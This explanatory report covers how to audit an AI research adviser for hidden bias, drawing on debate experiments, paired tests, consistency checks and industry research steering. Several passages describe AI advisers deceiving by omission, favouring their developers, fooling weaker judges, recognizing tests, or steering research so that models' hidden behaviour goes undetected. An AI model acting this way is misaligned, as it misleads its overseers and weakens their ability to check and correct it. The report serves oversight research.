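A second adviser may be more useful if it is biased in the opposite direction from the first. Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) analyzes a decision-maker who consults two informed experts in turn, each of whom wants a somewhat different decision from the one best for the decision-maker. Consulting both experts is always better than consulting one if their biases are opposite, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

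In the invented laboratory, for example, a second adviser that is also biased against funding interpretability has no incentive to correct an unfair remark about the detector, but one biased toward funding it does. Even with opposing biases, the experts don't reveal everything if each speaks only once, but Krishna and Morgan show that a longer exchange with a chance of rebuttal can bring out all the information.

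It is hard to find a second adviser that leans differently. The auditor doesn't know which way a model leans, if it leans at all, and two models with similar training may well lean the same way. Joint scoring rules make one adviser's gain the other's loss, which would set the two against each other if both tried to maximize their scores. A simpler method is to instruct a second adviser to argue for the neglected project.

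### Debate

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. Consultancy resembles a laboratory's conversation with its AI adviser. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in experiments in 2023 and 2024 were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

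In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge claims about little-known science and technology. They chose the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three short turns each. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy, which uses a single AI adviser, left it at about 50%.

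This is good evidence that an opposing case can correct a mistaken belief. But the judges still chose the wrong one of two options about four times in ten. Weighted voting among several human judges was more accurate, at 65.3%.

AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop may have been due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often if they had started out right than if they had started out wrong. A laboratory should therefore collect its advisers' opinions separately before they confer.

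*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when debate works. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Almost all the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

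A model might argue badly on purpose when told to defend a project it wants neglected. Training it to win debates could discourage this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. A solver trained alone learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic trained to expose the solver's mistakes, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Debate training also improved accuracy when the model was instructed to misbehave.

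The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research among the tasks that most need a method like this, but they tested it only on mathematics, where they could check the answers.

All these tasks have a correct answer, but choosing a research direction often doesn't have one that anyone can look up. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a three-month experiment in which AI researchers reliably checked one another's work when they ran the code. That check isn't possible for a detector that hasn't been built, because there is no code to run.

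The test closest to research judgment is *Tampered ML* (2026), which asked leading models to compare two proposed experiments that differed only in one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their answers depended on the order of the proposals. They also favored specific, transparent and conventional designs, even when the flaw was in those features. An AI judge with these biases would be easy to persuade with a detailed plan for the test questions, whatever the other side said.

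In a theoretical paper on debate, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) illustrate another limit with an AI that defends a claim from social science. The claim would be justified if most published papers supported it, and the AI says that two thirds do. If no more than half do, the AI must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers it lists as supporting the claim. A critic that checks one of the listed papers at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing a lie, and one that checks 11 has a 96% chance.

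If the AI says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one bad paper would overturn that majority, and the critic would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues let the critic win by showing that an argument is this fragile. They prove that no method can do much better without assuming more about how people judge the individual pieces of evidence.

Many recommendations between good projects are fragile in this way. An honest adviser would lose under these rules if its slight preference for the detector depended on one uncertain guess about larger models. The laboratory would learn that the case was close, but not which project to choose.

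Requesting one critique for each of the year's seven interpretability choices is still practical. The critic should come from a different developer and argue for the interpretability project, and a researcher should then check its specific claims. It might mention the six-week version of the detector that the original adviser left out, and the laboratory could use that information without deciding whether the omission was deliberate. But a critic that is also steering the laboratory away from interpretability could leave out the six-week version too.

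## Can paired or known-answer questions reveal a bias?

An auditor usually can't tell from a single recommendation whether bias influenced it, but can ask many questions that differ in only one respect and look for a pattern in the answers. Economists use this method to study discrimination in hiring, where an employer may have a good reason for ignoring any one application.

### Hiring audits

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers, randomly giving each résumé a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Because the names were assigned at random, other differences between the résumés can't explain the gap, although the experiment couldn't show why any particular employer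 hadn't called.

The experiment also varied the quality of the résumés. According to J-PAL, a research center on poverty, better résumés received 30% more callbacks than weaker ones if the name sounded White, but not significantly more if it sounded Black. An auditor of research advice could look for the same pattern by strengthening the evidence for two projects equally and checking whether the adviser's ratings rise equally. An unequal rise might show that the adviser demands more evidence for one project than for the other.

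For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating, using a method meant to keep false accusations to about 5% of the list.

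Judging one company is much harder than judging the whole group. Each company received about 770 applications. If a company replied to a quarter of them, chance would typically move its measured gap by about three percentage points, more than the average gap. An auditor of a single AI adviser faces the same problem but can cheaply ask it thousands of questions to reduce the effect of chance.

### A patient who needed no treatment

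Hiring audits show that employers treat similar applicants differently, but they don't show which applicants the employers should have called. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel knew the right answer in advance in their field experiment, *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017). They sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists. The Journalist's Resource describes him as a man in his twenties with a recent X-ray and one superficial cavity. Swiss guidelines recommend brushing such a cavity and checking it again after a year, not filling it.

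The dentists recommended unnecessary treatment in 28% of the 180 visits. Some may have sincerely thought the tooth needed a filling. But unnecessary recommendations were more common at practices that could offer an early appointment, and a dentist with an empty schedule has more to gain from extra work. This suggests a financial motive but doesn't prove one, because bad dentists may also have fewer patients.

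The researchers also varied how wealthy and well educated the patient seemed. In the published version of *Health Services as Credence Goods*, the higher-status patient received significantly fewer unnecessary recommendations in standard visits. The experiment combined a known-answer question with a comparison in which only one feature changed, and an auditor can use both with an AI adviser.

### A paired test for research advice

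Suppose the laboratory suspects that its adviser marks down projects that would make AI systems easier to oversee. The auditor writes two versions of a proposal for a tool that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is false. In the first, a company will use the tool to restrict models that conceal information, and in the second, it will use the tool to pass difficult questions to a larger model. The method, data, staff and budget are the same in both.

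The auditor asks for the chance that the tool will reach 80% accuracy within six months. Each version goes into a separate conversation, so the adviser never sees the two together. The auditor then repeats this with many different proposals and averages the differences:

average difference = (1/n) Σ (a_i − b_i)

Here a_i is the adviser's forecast for the ordinary version of proposal i, b_i is its forecast for the oversight version, and n is the number of pairs. An honest adviser's average should be close to zero.

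A single pair reveals almost nothing. Suppose an honest adviser's two forecasts typically differ by ten points because of wording and chance. It would then rate the oversight version at least three points lower in 38% of pairs. To detect an average slant of three points, with a 5% significance level and 80% power, the auditor would need:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 10 / 3]² ≈ 87 pairs

The adviser could answer these in an afternoon.

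The auditor has to choose the question carefully, because a change that should make no difference to one question may matter to another.

| What the auditor changes | An honest answer should stay the same | An honest answer may change |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the finished tool: oversight or efficiency | Will the tool reach 80% accuracy? | How much would the tool be worth to the laboratory? |
| Beneficiary: the adviser's developer or a rival | Is the experiment well designed? | Will the company give the laboratory access to its models? |
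| Sponsor: a charity or an AI company, with the same budget | How many weeks will the work take? | Will the sponsor allow publication of a bad result? |

Some features, such as prestige, are harder to classify. A good journal is some evidence of good work, so an honest adviser might reasonably take it into account. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer science papers. They kept the titles and abstracts the same but swapped the authors, citation counts and places of publication between prestigious and obscure papers. The recommendation changed in 2,328 of 5,940 comparisons, or 39%. Jinadu and colleagues call this bias because the user had asked for the paper that best addressed a question, and the model didn't disclose that prestige had affected its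 choice.

When told to ignore prestige, the models mentioned it much less in their explanations, but its effect on their choices did not fall as much. An auditor who read only the explanations would have overestimated how well the instruction worked.

In any such test, some recommendations change because models are sensitive to wording in general. *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about as much of the text but keeps the meaning. Under this standard, only 5 of 120 tests on a set of altered medical cases remained statistically significant. The method still detected gender bias in a different set of texts, so it doesn't make every effect disappear.

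The direction of the changes also helps reveal a bias. If an honest adviser changes 30 recommendations in 200 pairs at random, about half of the changes should go against oversight, and there is less than a 1% chance that 22 or more will. Jinadu and colleagues found that changes tended to favor the more prestigious papers, which random variation would not explain.

### Favoritism in language models

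The audit most similar to a test for slanted research advice is about a career decision. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used a scenario in which a user with an interesting job considers an offer of a better-paid but duller one. The user asks only for relevant research papers, with two-sentence summaries. The researchers varied only the companies involved.

One of the papers argues that employees can make a dull job more meaningful by reshaping it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The model's summaries of the paper also differed, averaging 60 in the first case and 53 in the second on an AI judge's scale from 0 (stay) to 100 (leave). A user who saw only one of these lists could not have known that it would have been different if another company had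 been named.

This misleads by omission and emphasis, much as in the invented laboratory, though Fable 5 was more open about it than a careful adviser trying to misdirect someone would be. When the offer came from Anthropic, it mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers, while most of the other models did so less than 1% of the time. All the Claude models favored Anthropic in this test, OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's slightly disfavored Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse by comparison.

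Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, studied favoritism without exact pairs, because a real scandal at one company has no exact copy at another. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They then compared each model with other models on the same stories, and with its own treatment of stories about other companies. On a scale from 0 (no favoritism) to 1 (complete favoritism), they estimated that models favored their own developers by 0.15 at xAI, 0.08 at DeepSeek, 0.05 at Anthropic and 0.04 at OpenAI. They found no evidence of favoritism in models from Alibaba, Meta and Google.

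The suggested explanations are that the developers may have wanted this behavior, that training the models may have caused it by accident, or that the models may have developed a goal of protecting their developers. The results fit all three, and a paired test on oversight projects wouldn't reveal the adviser's intentions either.

A paired test can help distinguish steering from sycophancy if the auditor varies the opinion the user seems to hold. Sycophantic advice would follow the user's opinion. In examples from *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), models instead moved users on both sides toward the model's own opinion. The models gave both users the same even-handed introduction and didn't say they disagreed with either.

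An AI that prefers AI-written text in general can also seem to favor its own writing. Earlier research found that language models prefer text written by language models, even when people don't. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), whose author sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, reanalyzes those results. Five models each chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people, but the analysis found no clear sign that a model preferred its own writing. If an adviser ranks AI-written research proposals above human ones, the auditor should check whether other companies' models do the same before concluding that it favors its own writing.

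Models also seem to favor some research topics. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) compared two models' quality scores for journal articles. The models' topic preferences differed, so at least one model must be biased. Funders who used such scores might support more virus research and less survey research. According to the study, this risk shouldn't be exaggerated, since human panels have biases too.

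### Contradictions among a model's own answers

A paired test checks for one kind of inconsistency. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a more general method for cases where nobody knows the right answers. If the answers to several questions must be logically related in some way and the model's answers aren't, at least one of them is wrong, although the auditor can't tell which.

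One consistency test used Leela, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Rotating a board without pawns shouldn't change who is winning, but in some positions it drastically changed Leela's evaluation. Such large errors were rare, but a search designed to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many as random testing did.

Language models contradicted themselves more often. GPT-4 badly violated a basic rule of conditional probability in 59% of the tests of that rule. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5 initially refused bail but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. These models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

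*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts against ten consistency rules and measured violations by the profit a bettor could guarantee. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. A bettor could sell it a contract on each outcome for a total of $1.10 and pay out only $1. OpenAI's o1-mini was at least this inconsistent on more than half of the pairs of a question and its opposite.

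More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. The study tested few forecasters, and the correlation may only reflect that better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Forcing a model to satisfy particular rules made it more consistent on those rules but not reliably more accurate.

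The laboratory could use such a rule to check a forecast about the detector. Suppose the adviser says that the detector has a 30% chance of being useful. In separate conversations, it says that a pilot has a 70% chance of working, that the detector has a 60% chance of being useful if the pilot works, and that it has a 10% chance if the pilot fails. These answers imply a different figure:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%

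The adviser may have lowered the overall forecast without adjusting the others, or it may be bad at arithmetic. The auditor could repeat the check on many projects and see whether the overall forecasts are too low mainly for interpretability projects.

However, a careful adviser could lower all its forecasts together and still pass consistency checks. Suppose it gives the pilot a 50% chance of success, and the detector a 55% chance of being useful if the pilot succeeds and 5% if it fails. The detector's overall chance of being useful is then exactly 30%. Paleka and colleagues point out that even answering 50% to every question passes several of the checks.

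A paired test might also miss an adviser that marks down all interpretability research. The auditor can change what a company will do with a detector, but can't remove the interpretability without creating a different project. Both versions therefore involve interpretability, and the adviser will mark them down equally. To detect this bias, the auditor needs to know how some of the projects turned out.

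### Questions the auditor can already answer

Laboratories have unpublished results, including many failures. An auditor could describe two finished projects as proposals and ask the adviser which to fund. The adviser can't look up the results because they are unpublished, and the auditor already has them. The unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used to measure accuracy could be used the same way.

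Collecting the 26 interpretability choices needed to catch a reversing adviser would take almost four years. The auditor could run the same test in a day with 26 pairs of finished projects. The two projects in a pair needn't have competed for funding, so the laboratory could match finished interpretability projects with other finished work on similar problems. It should use each project only once, because ten interpretability projects and ten others can make 100 pairs but provide far fewer than 100 independent pieces of evidence.

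A poor score could still mean that the adviser doesn't know much about interpretability. The auditor can partly separate ignorance from slant by making paired versions of the known-answer questions. Suppose 60% of the tools in a set of finished projects reached their accuracy target. The adviser gives them an average chance of 60% when the proposals mention efficiency, but 50% when the same proposals mention oversight. The efficiency forecasts suggest that the adviser has a reasonable idea of how often such tools work, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the lower oversight forecasts. Without the projects' results, the auditor wouldn't know whether the adviser was too pessimistic about oversight or too optimistic about efficiency.

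Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, used official records in a similar way. They asked 11 models to estimate salaries and changed only the job title. Replacing an ordinary title with an AI-related one raised the average estimate by 10.2%. In the matched records, AI jobs paid only 2.7% more, so most of the increase was unjustified. In a wider comparison, the models overestimated AI salaries by 11.0% and other salaries by 3.5%. The records were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, although they couldn't search for them during the test.

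Unpublished research results take more preparation to use as test questions than salary records do. Researchers who know that a project failed may describe it less enthusiastically, so the auditor should use the original proposal where possible. Failed projects are also more likely to stay unpublished, so each question should pair one success with one failure. Otherwise the adviser could score well by always predicting failure. The auditor also has to keep the results out of any files the adviser can read, and stop using a question once its answer is published.

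### What to test, and whether the adviser notices

An auditor can run a paired test only on a feature they have thought of. The AI's advice might be biased by how a research direction affects oversight or the AI's developer, or by something the auditor would never consider. *Prestige over merit* (2025) found that the bias in language models' reviews of scientific papers came mainly from the prestige of the author's institution. In the paper recommendations that Jinadu and colleagues studied, the institution had almost no effect, and the place of publication mattered most. An auditor who relied on either result could have tested the wrong feature in the other task.

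Testing many features takes more questions. With 20 features, correcting for the number of tests raises the pairs needed for each feature from about 87 to 166. That is about 3,300 pairs in total, which is still practical with an AI adviser.

Asking the model what it likes may narrow the search for bias. Betley and colleagues had models rate 100 leisure activities, then asked them in new conversations to choose between two activities at random for a group of friends. The "random" choices of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.82 with its stated preferences. The correlation fell only to 0.53 when the model could use a clock as a source of random numbers, because it often decided how to interpret the time after seeing the clock. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. An auditor could similarly ask the adviser which research areas it would like to see grow, then test those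 areas first. But an adviser that was deliberately hiding its preferences might not answer honestly.

The AI might also recognize the test. The employers and dentists had no particular reason to suspect one, but models often suspect they are being tested, as in the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios. Finke and Casper found at least 23 answers in which two Claude models voiced suspicion, typically about news too recent for them to know. The newest models in the study also showed the least favoritism toward their developers, which could mean that they are fairer or better at noticing tests. Betley and colleagues found that telling models they were being evaluated reduced bias on average in one of their tasks.

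To make the test harder to recognize, the auditor could start with a real question about a project, let the adviser answer it, and then send a second version that gives a different use for the results. An adviser that remembers past conversations might notice the near-copy, so the auditor should wait a few weeks and rewrite the text. But rewriting adds noise. If it raised the typical difference between an honest adviser's two forecasts from 10 points to 15, detecting a three-point slant would take 196 pairs instead of 87.

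## How was the steering of research by industry found out?

Companies have long steered research away from questions that might hurt their sales, often by paying for sound work on other questions. Outsiders eventually discovered some of this steering, and their methods are useful to anyone auditing an AI adviser.

### Tobacco

In December 1952, *Reader's Digest* published "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, doctors reported that cigarette tar caused cancers in mice. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts the tobacco industry's response, drawing on a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In December 1953, the heads of six US companies agreed to use science to counter these findings. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John Hill, who ran a public-relations firm, had convinced them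 that supporting research would work better than shunning it. In 1954 they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. The industry's internal research had already linked smoking to health risks.

The committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His finding was important, but it also gave the companies something else to blame for the disease. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) lists other causes of lung disease that the industry promoted research on, including air pollution, coal smoke and early marriage.

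Much of the work was sound because good scientists did it. Nobel Prize winners and members of the National Academy of Sciences took tobacco money for research, according to Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996). Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco funds school research* reported that, according to critics, an independent board chose the council's grants in basic science, while industry lawyers ran an informal board for "special projects".

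O'Connor and Freeborn use probability to explain how accurate research can draw attention away from a product. Their example is Coca-Cola, which funded research on exercise and obesity. Suppose people know that obesity has risen, and think there is a 77% chance that sugary drinks are a cause. If they then learn that inactivity is also a cause, they should lower that figure to 63%, because inactivity accounts for some of the rise.

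O'Connor and Freeborn argue that 63% is not necessarily the better estimate, even if the research on exercise is right, because the company chooses which cause people hear about, so they learn a lot about exercise and too little about sugar. In the invented laboratory, the adviser could recommend excellent studies of how people misuse AI systems. The more failures these studies explained, the less reason the laboratory would see to look inside the models. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes a similar shift of blame from products to users in research on misinformation and polarization.

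The committee's name made the tobacco industry's interest in its work clear, but outsiders didn't know how it chose projects. That changed when internal papers from the company Brown and Williamson and others reached researchers through an anonymous source, Congress and a former executive. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* found that lawyers had helped select outside projects and that scientific merit had played little role, contrary to what the industry had said in public. The industry had used the results to get good publicity and deflect attention from tobacco.

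*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first research based on internal tobacco documents to 1995, 41 years after the committee was founded. Lawsuits also brought out evidence. In *Haines*, the plaintiff presented evidence that the companies had diverted research that might implicate smoking to the secret special-projects division, according to SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*.

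A legal settlement dissolved the council in 1998 (*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*). In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found the major companies liable for racketeering and concluded that they had covered up the risks of smoking for decades (American Lung Association, *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*). The internal documents were damaging because they showed that the companies had privately believed something different from what they told the public.

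### Sugar

The sugar case is less clear. In the 1960s, the Sugar Research Foundation, an industry group, paid three Harvard nutrition scientists to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in 1967 with no mention of the foundation's funding.

In 2016, Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz argued in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the review had used a double standard when it criticized the evidence linking sugar to heart disease. The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer disagreed in a 2018 article, which is summarized in Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Researchers Challenge Claims That Sugar Industry Shifted Blame to Fat*. They argued that the Harvard group had just finished a study, paid for by the dairy industry, which found that saturated fat raised cholesterol and that sugar had little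 effect, and that the sugar industry paid for the review after hearing about these findings. They also argued that most experts already blamed fat and that journals did not yet require authors to disclose their funding.

Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Glantz replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018) that scientists have always had a duty to judge evidence by objective criteria, whatever they already believed. They also said they had never concluded that the review changed the course of nutrition science. Johns and Oppenheimer answered that members of the group had told journalists it did, saying for example that it helped "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". They added that nobody had shown that the review would have been different without the sugar industry's money.

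The historians make a good case that the Harvard scientists believed what they wrote. This doesn't clear the foundation, though, because a sponsor that wants a particular conclusion can pay people who have already reached it. As further evidence, Kearns and colleagues say that in the 1970s the foundation stopped funding a project and did not disclose its early results, which had strengthened the case that sugar raises triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Johns and Oppenheimer's reply does not discuss that project.

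Kearns found some of the industry's papers almost by luck. In 2010, for an earlier study of tooth-decay research, *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, she searched Google for the foundation's later name and the word "archives". The search led her to 319 relevant documents in a university library, among the files of Roger Adams, a chemist who had advised the foundation. According to O'Connor and Freeborn, the industry had promoted research on a tooth-decay vaccine and on enzymes to break up dental plaque, either of which might have let people keep eating as much sugar.

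Johns and Oppenheimer warn that one industry's papers give a narrow view. An investigator who reads only the sugar industry's papers will miss the influence of egg and dairy producers, who were funding research that blamed sugar at the same time.

### The pattern of funding

Investigators can also compare what different sponsors pay for, without seeing any private documents. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 articles on how corporate sponsors influence the choice of research questions. In 19 of them, industry tended to favor research on things it could sell. According to Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*, medical companies funded research on drugs and devices, and food companies funded studies of single nutrients more than studies of whole diets. A diet is harder to sell than a nutrient,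 which a company can add to a product and advertise.

Fabbri and colleagues conclude that corporate interests can drive research away from the questions that matter most for public health. The pattern doesn't show that the companies wanted those questions neglected, since a drug company that funds drug trials may never have considered studying exercise. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, said at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) that internal documents had given good insight into how the bias might work. She also suggested interviewing researchers and funders.

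### Paying honest scientists

In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner explain how a sponsor can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. Scientists use different methods, some of which produce results that suit the sponsor more often. The sponsor funds scientists who already use those methods. Those scientists can then run larger studies, publish more and train more students, and a field that rewards productivity will promote them.

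Weatherall and colleagues describe one of Holman and Bruner's examples, a class of heart drugs. Studies that measured whether the drugs reduced arrhythmia, or irregular heartbeat, found them highly successful. Later studies that measured deaths found that the drugs substantially increased them. Industry had funded the arrhythmia studies but not the studies of deaths.

Industry funding can change a field quickly. Suppose half the researchers measure arrhythmia and half count deaths, and all their successors keep their teacher's method. If industry money lets each arrhythmia researcher train twice as many successors as each researcher who counts deaths, the share measuring arrhythmia rises to 67% after one generation, 80% after two and 89% after three, without anyone changing their mind or faking a result.

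An AI adviser could do something similar by choosing which honest researchers to recommend. To keep models' hidden behavior from being discovered, it could favor groups whose tests are quick to run and rarely find a problem. Checking those groups' papers for mistakes wouldn't reveal this, just as checking the arrhythmia studies for errors wouldn't have revealed the deaths. The auditor would need a different measurement, such as trying the recommended tests on a model deliberately trained to conceal facts.

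### Sharing only some of the results

Weatherall and colleagues model a propagandist who doesn't pay for research. In their simulations, scientists compare an old treatment that works 50% of the time with a new one that might be slightly better or slightly worse. Policy makers run no experiments but hear results from some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every result and forwards to the policy makers only those that make the new treatment look worse, all of which are genuine.

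One set of simulations had 20 scientists, each testing a treatment on ten patients per round. The new treatment's true success rate was 55%. Without a propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'. When a propagandist was added, policy makers who listened to few scientists became convinced that the old treatment was better, even though every scientist was by then more than 99% sure that the new one was better.

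To see why, suppose that in a single round all 20 scientists test the new treatment and a policy maker listens to ten of them. The policy maker is deciding whether the treatment works 55% or 45% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds in favor of 55% by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same amount. An average study has one more success than failure, so ten studies multiply the odds by about 1.22¹⁰, or 7.4.

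But by chance, 26% of such studies have more failures than successes. The propagandist therefore has about 5.2 of them to forward each round. They average only 3.5 successes out of ten, and together they divide the odds by about 24:

new odds = old odds × 7.4 / 24

The policy makers start out 25% confident in the new treatment, on average. Their confidence falls to about 9% after one round like this and to about 1% after three. Without the propagandist, it would have risen to 71% after the first round.

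This calculation counts some studies twice, because the policy maker also hears about half of the forwarded results directly. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist was weaker, but the results were otherwise similar. In the example, removing it would make the policy maker's confidence rise to about 34% after the first round instead of falling to 9%. A laboratory should therefore check whether an adviser's evidence is new or repeats studies the laboratory has already considered.

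Larger studies also help, because fewer of them mislead by chance. With 100 patients instead of ten, about 13% of studies would have more failures than successes, and with 1,000 patients, fewer than 0.1% would. Adding scientists doesn't necessarily help, because if the policy maker still listens to only ten scientists, the extra ones mainly give the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

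By contrast, a propagandist that pays for research should run the smallest studies possible. With enough money for 1,000 patients, it could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the roughly 450 in which the new treatment failed. A single study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly favor the treatment, leaving the propagandist with nothing to publish.

The model shows that selective sharing can work, but it doesn't measure how much this delayed action on smoking. Weatherall and colleagues rely on historical evidence for that. They also found that journalists can slow learning unintentionally. When a simulated journalist reported one study on each side every round, policy makers approached the truth much more slowly than if they had seen all the results. An AI adviser that always gives one paper for and one against may have the same effect, and the auditor shouldn't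 take this habit as a sign of a hidden aim.

An auditor can detect selective sharing without knowing which treatment is better. If 26% of the studies on a question are unfavorable and the adviser cites five, all unfavorable, the chance of that happening in a random selection is about 0.1%. But the auditor needs a complete list of the studies from a source other than the adviser.

### What exposed each case

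| Case | What exposed it | Did this show what the sponsor intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco research council | Leaked documents and lawsuits | Yes |
| Sugar-funded review | Papers in archives | Disputed |
| Industry's choice of research topics | Comparisons of what sponsors funded | No |
| Heart drugs | Studies that counted deaths | No |

Knowing about a conflict of interest helped investigators decide where to look and made skewed results easier to interpret, though it exposed none of these cases by itself. Tobacco in Australia reports that a 2017 review examined tobacco-related papers in a toxicology journal and found that 76% of those with industry-affiliated authors had conclusions favorable to the industry, while none had unfavorable ones. Without knowing where the authors worked, readers would have had no reason to group those papers together.

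### What is different about an AI adviser?

An auditor can question an AI adviser again under different conditions, which no one can do with the Harvard scientists. Johns and Oppenheimer objected that the 1967 review might have been the same without the sugar industry's money. If an AI had written it, an auditor could check this with a paired test by having the same model write the review 200 times and mentioning the sponsor in half of the requests.

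The tobacco council's critics could read the studies it funded, but not the applications it turned down. A laboratory that uses an AI adviser can save every option it shows the AI, along with the AI's ranking and reasons, so that an auditor can also see what the AI rejected.

The studies covered by the 19 articles could be sorted by who had paid for them, because a food company's interests are obvious. But the auditor doesn't know what interests an AI adviser has, if any.

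Steering by an AI may also leave no paper trail. The tobacco companies wrote memos because they needed to coordinate, and some people with access to them eventually leaked them. A model can slant a recommendation without communicating with anyone. Its written reasoning is the nearest equivalent to a memo but, as Anthropic acknowledges, may not reveal the motive. If a developer had deliberately trained the model to steer research, employees could leak the evidence or a court could demand it, but if the preference arose by accident, there would be no instructions to find.

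The tobacco companies also never controlled all the research on smoking. Other scientists kept publishing evidence that it caused cancer, which is how outsiders knew that the industry was drawing attention away from a real danger. In nutrition, the sugar and dairy industries each paid for research that blamed the other's products. If most laboratories ask the same few AI models what to study, there may be much less independent research for comparison. Fabbri and colleagues recommend more independent funding to counter corporate influence. Laboratories could similarly set aside part of their budgets for projects that people choose before consulting any AI. If those projects regularly included promising interpretability work that the adviser had ranked near the bottom, the auditor could start by examining how the adviser ranks interpretability research.

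## Do people notice misleading advice, or follow it anyway?

An adviser that tries to steer a laboratory away from interpretability does little harm if the researchers ignore it. The harm depends on reliance, which is how far their decisions move toward the advice. Psychologists have measured reliance for decades, mostly with human advisers and simple questions. More recently, several groups have measured it with deliberately biased AI advisers.

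### How far does advice move people?

In the standard experiment, a person estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and answers again. The *weight of advice* is the share of the gap that the person closes:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. If a researcher gives the detector a 60% chance of success, the adviser says 20%, and the researcher settles on 48%, the weight is (48 − 60)/(20 − 60), or 0.3.

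*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Moving halfway is best when the two estimates are independent and equally accurate, so people usually give advice too little weight. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* suggests this may be because people stay too close to their own first number, and because they know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's.

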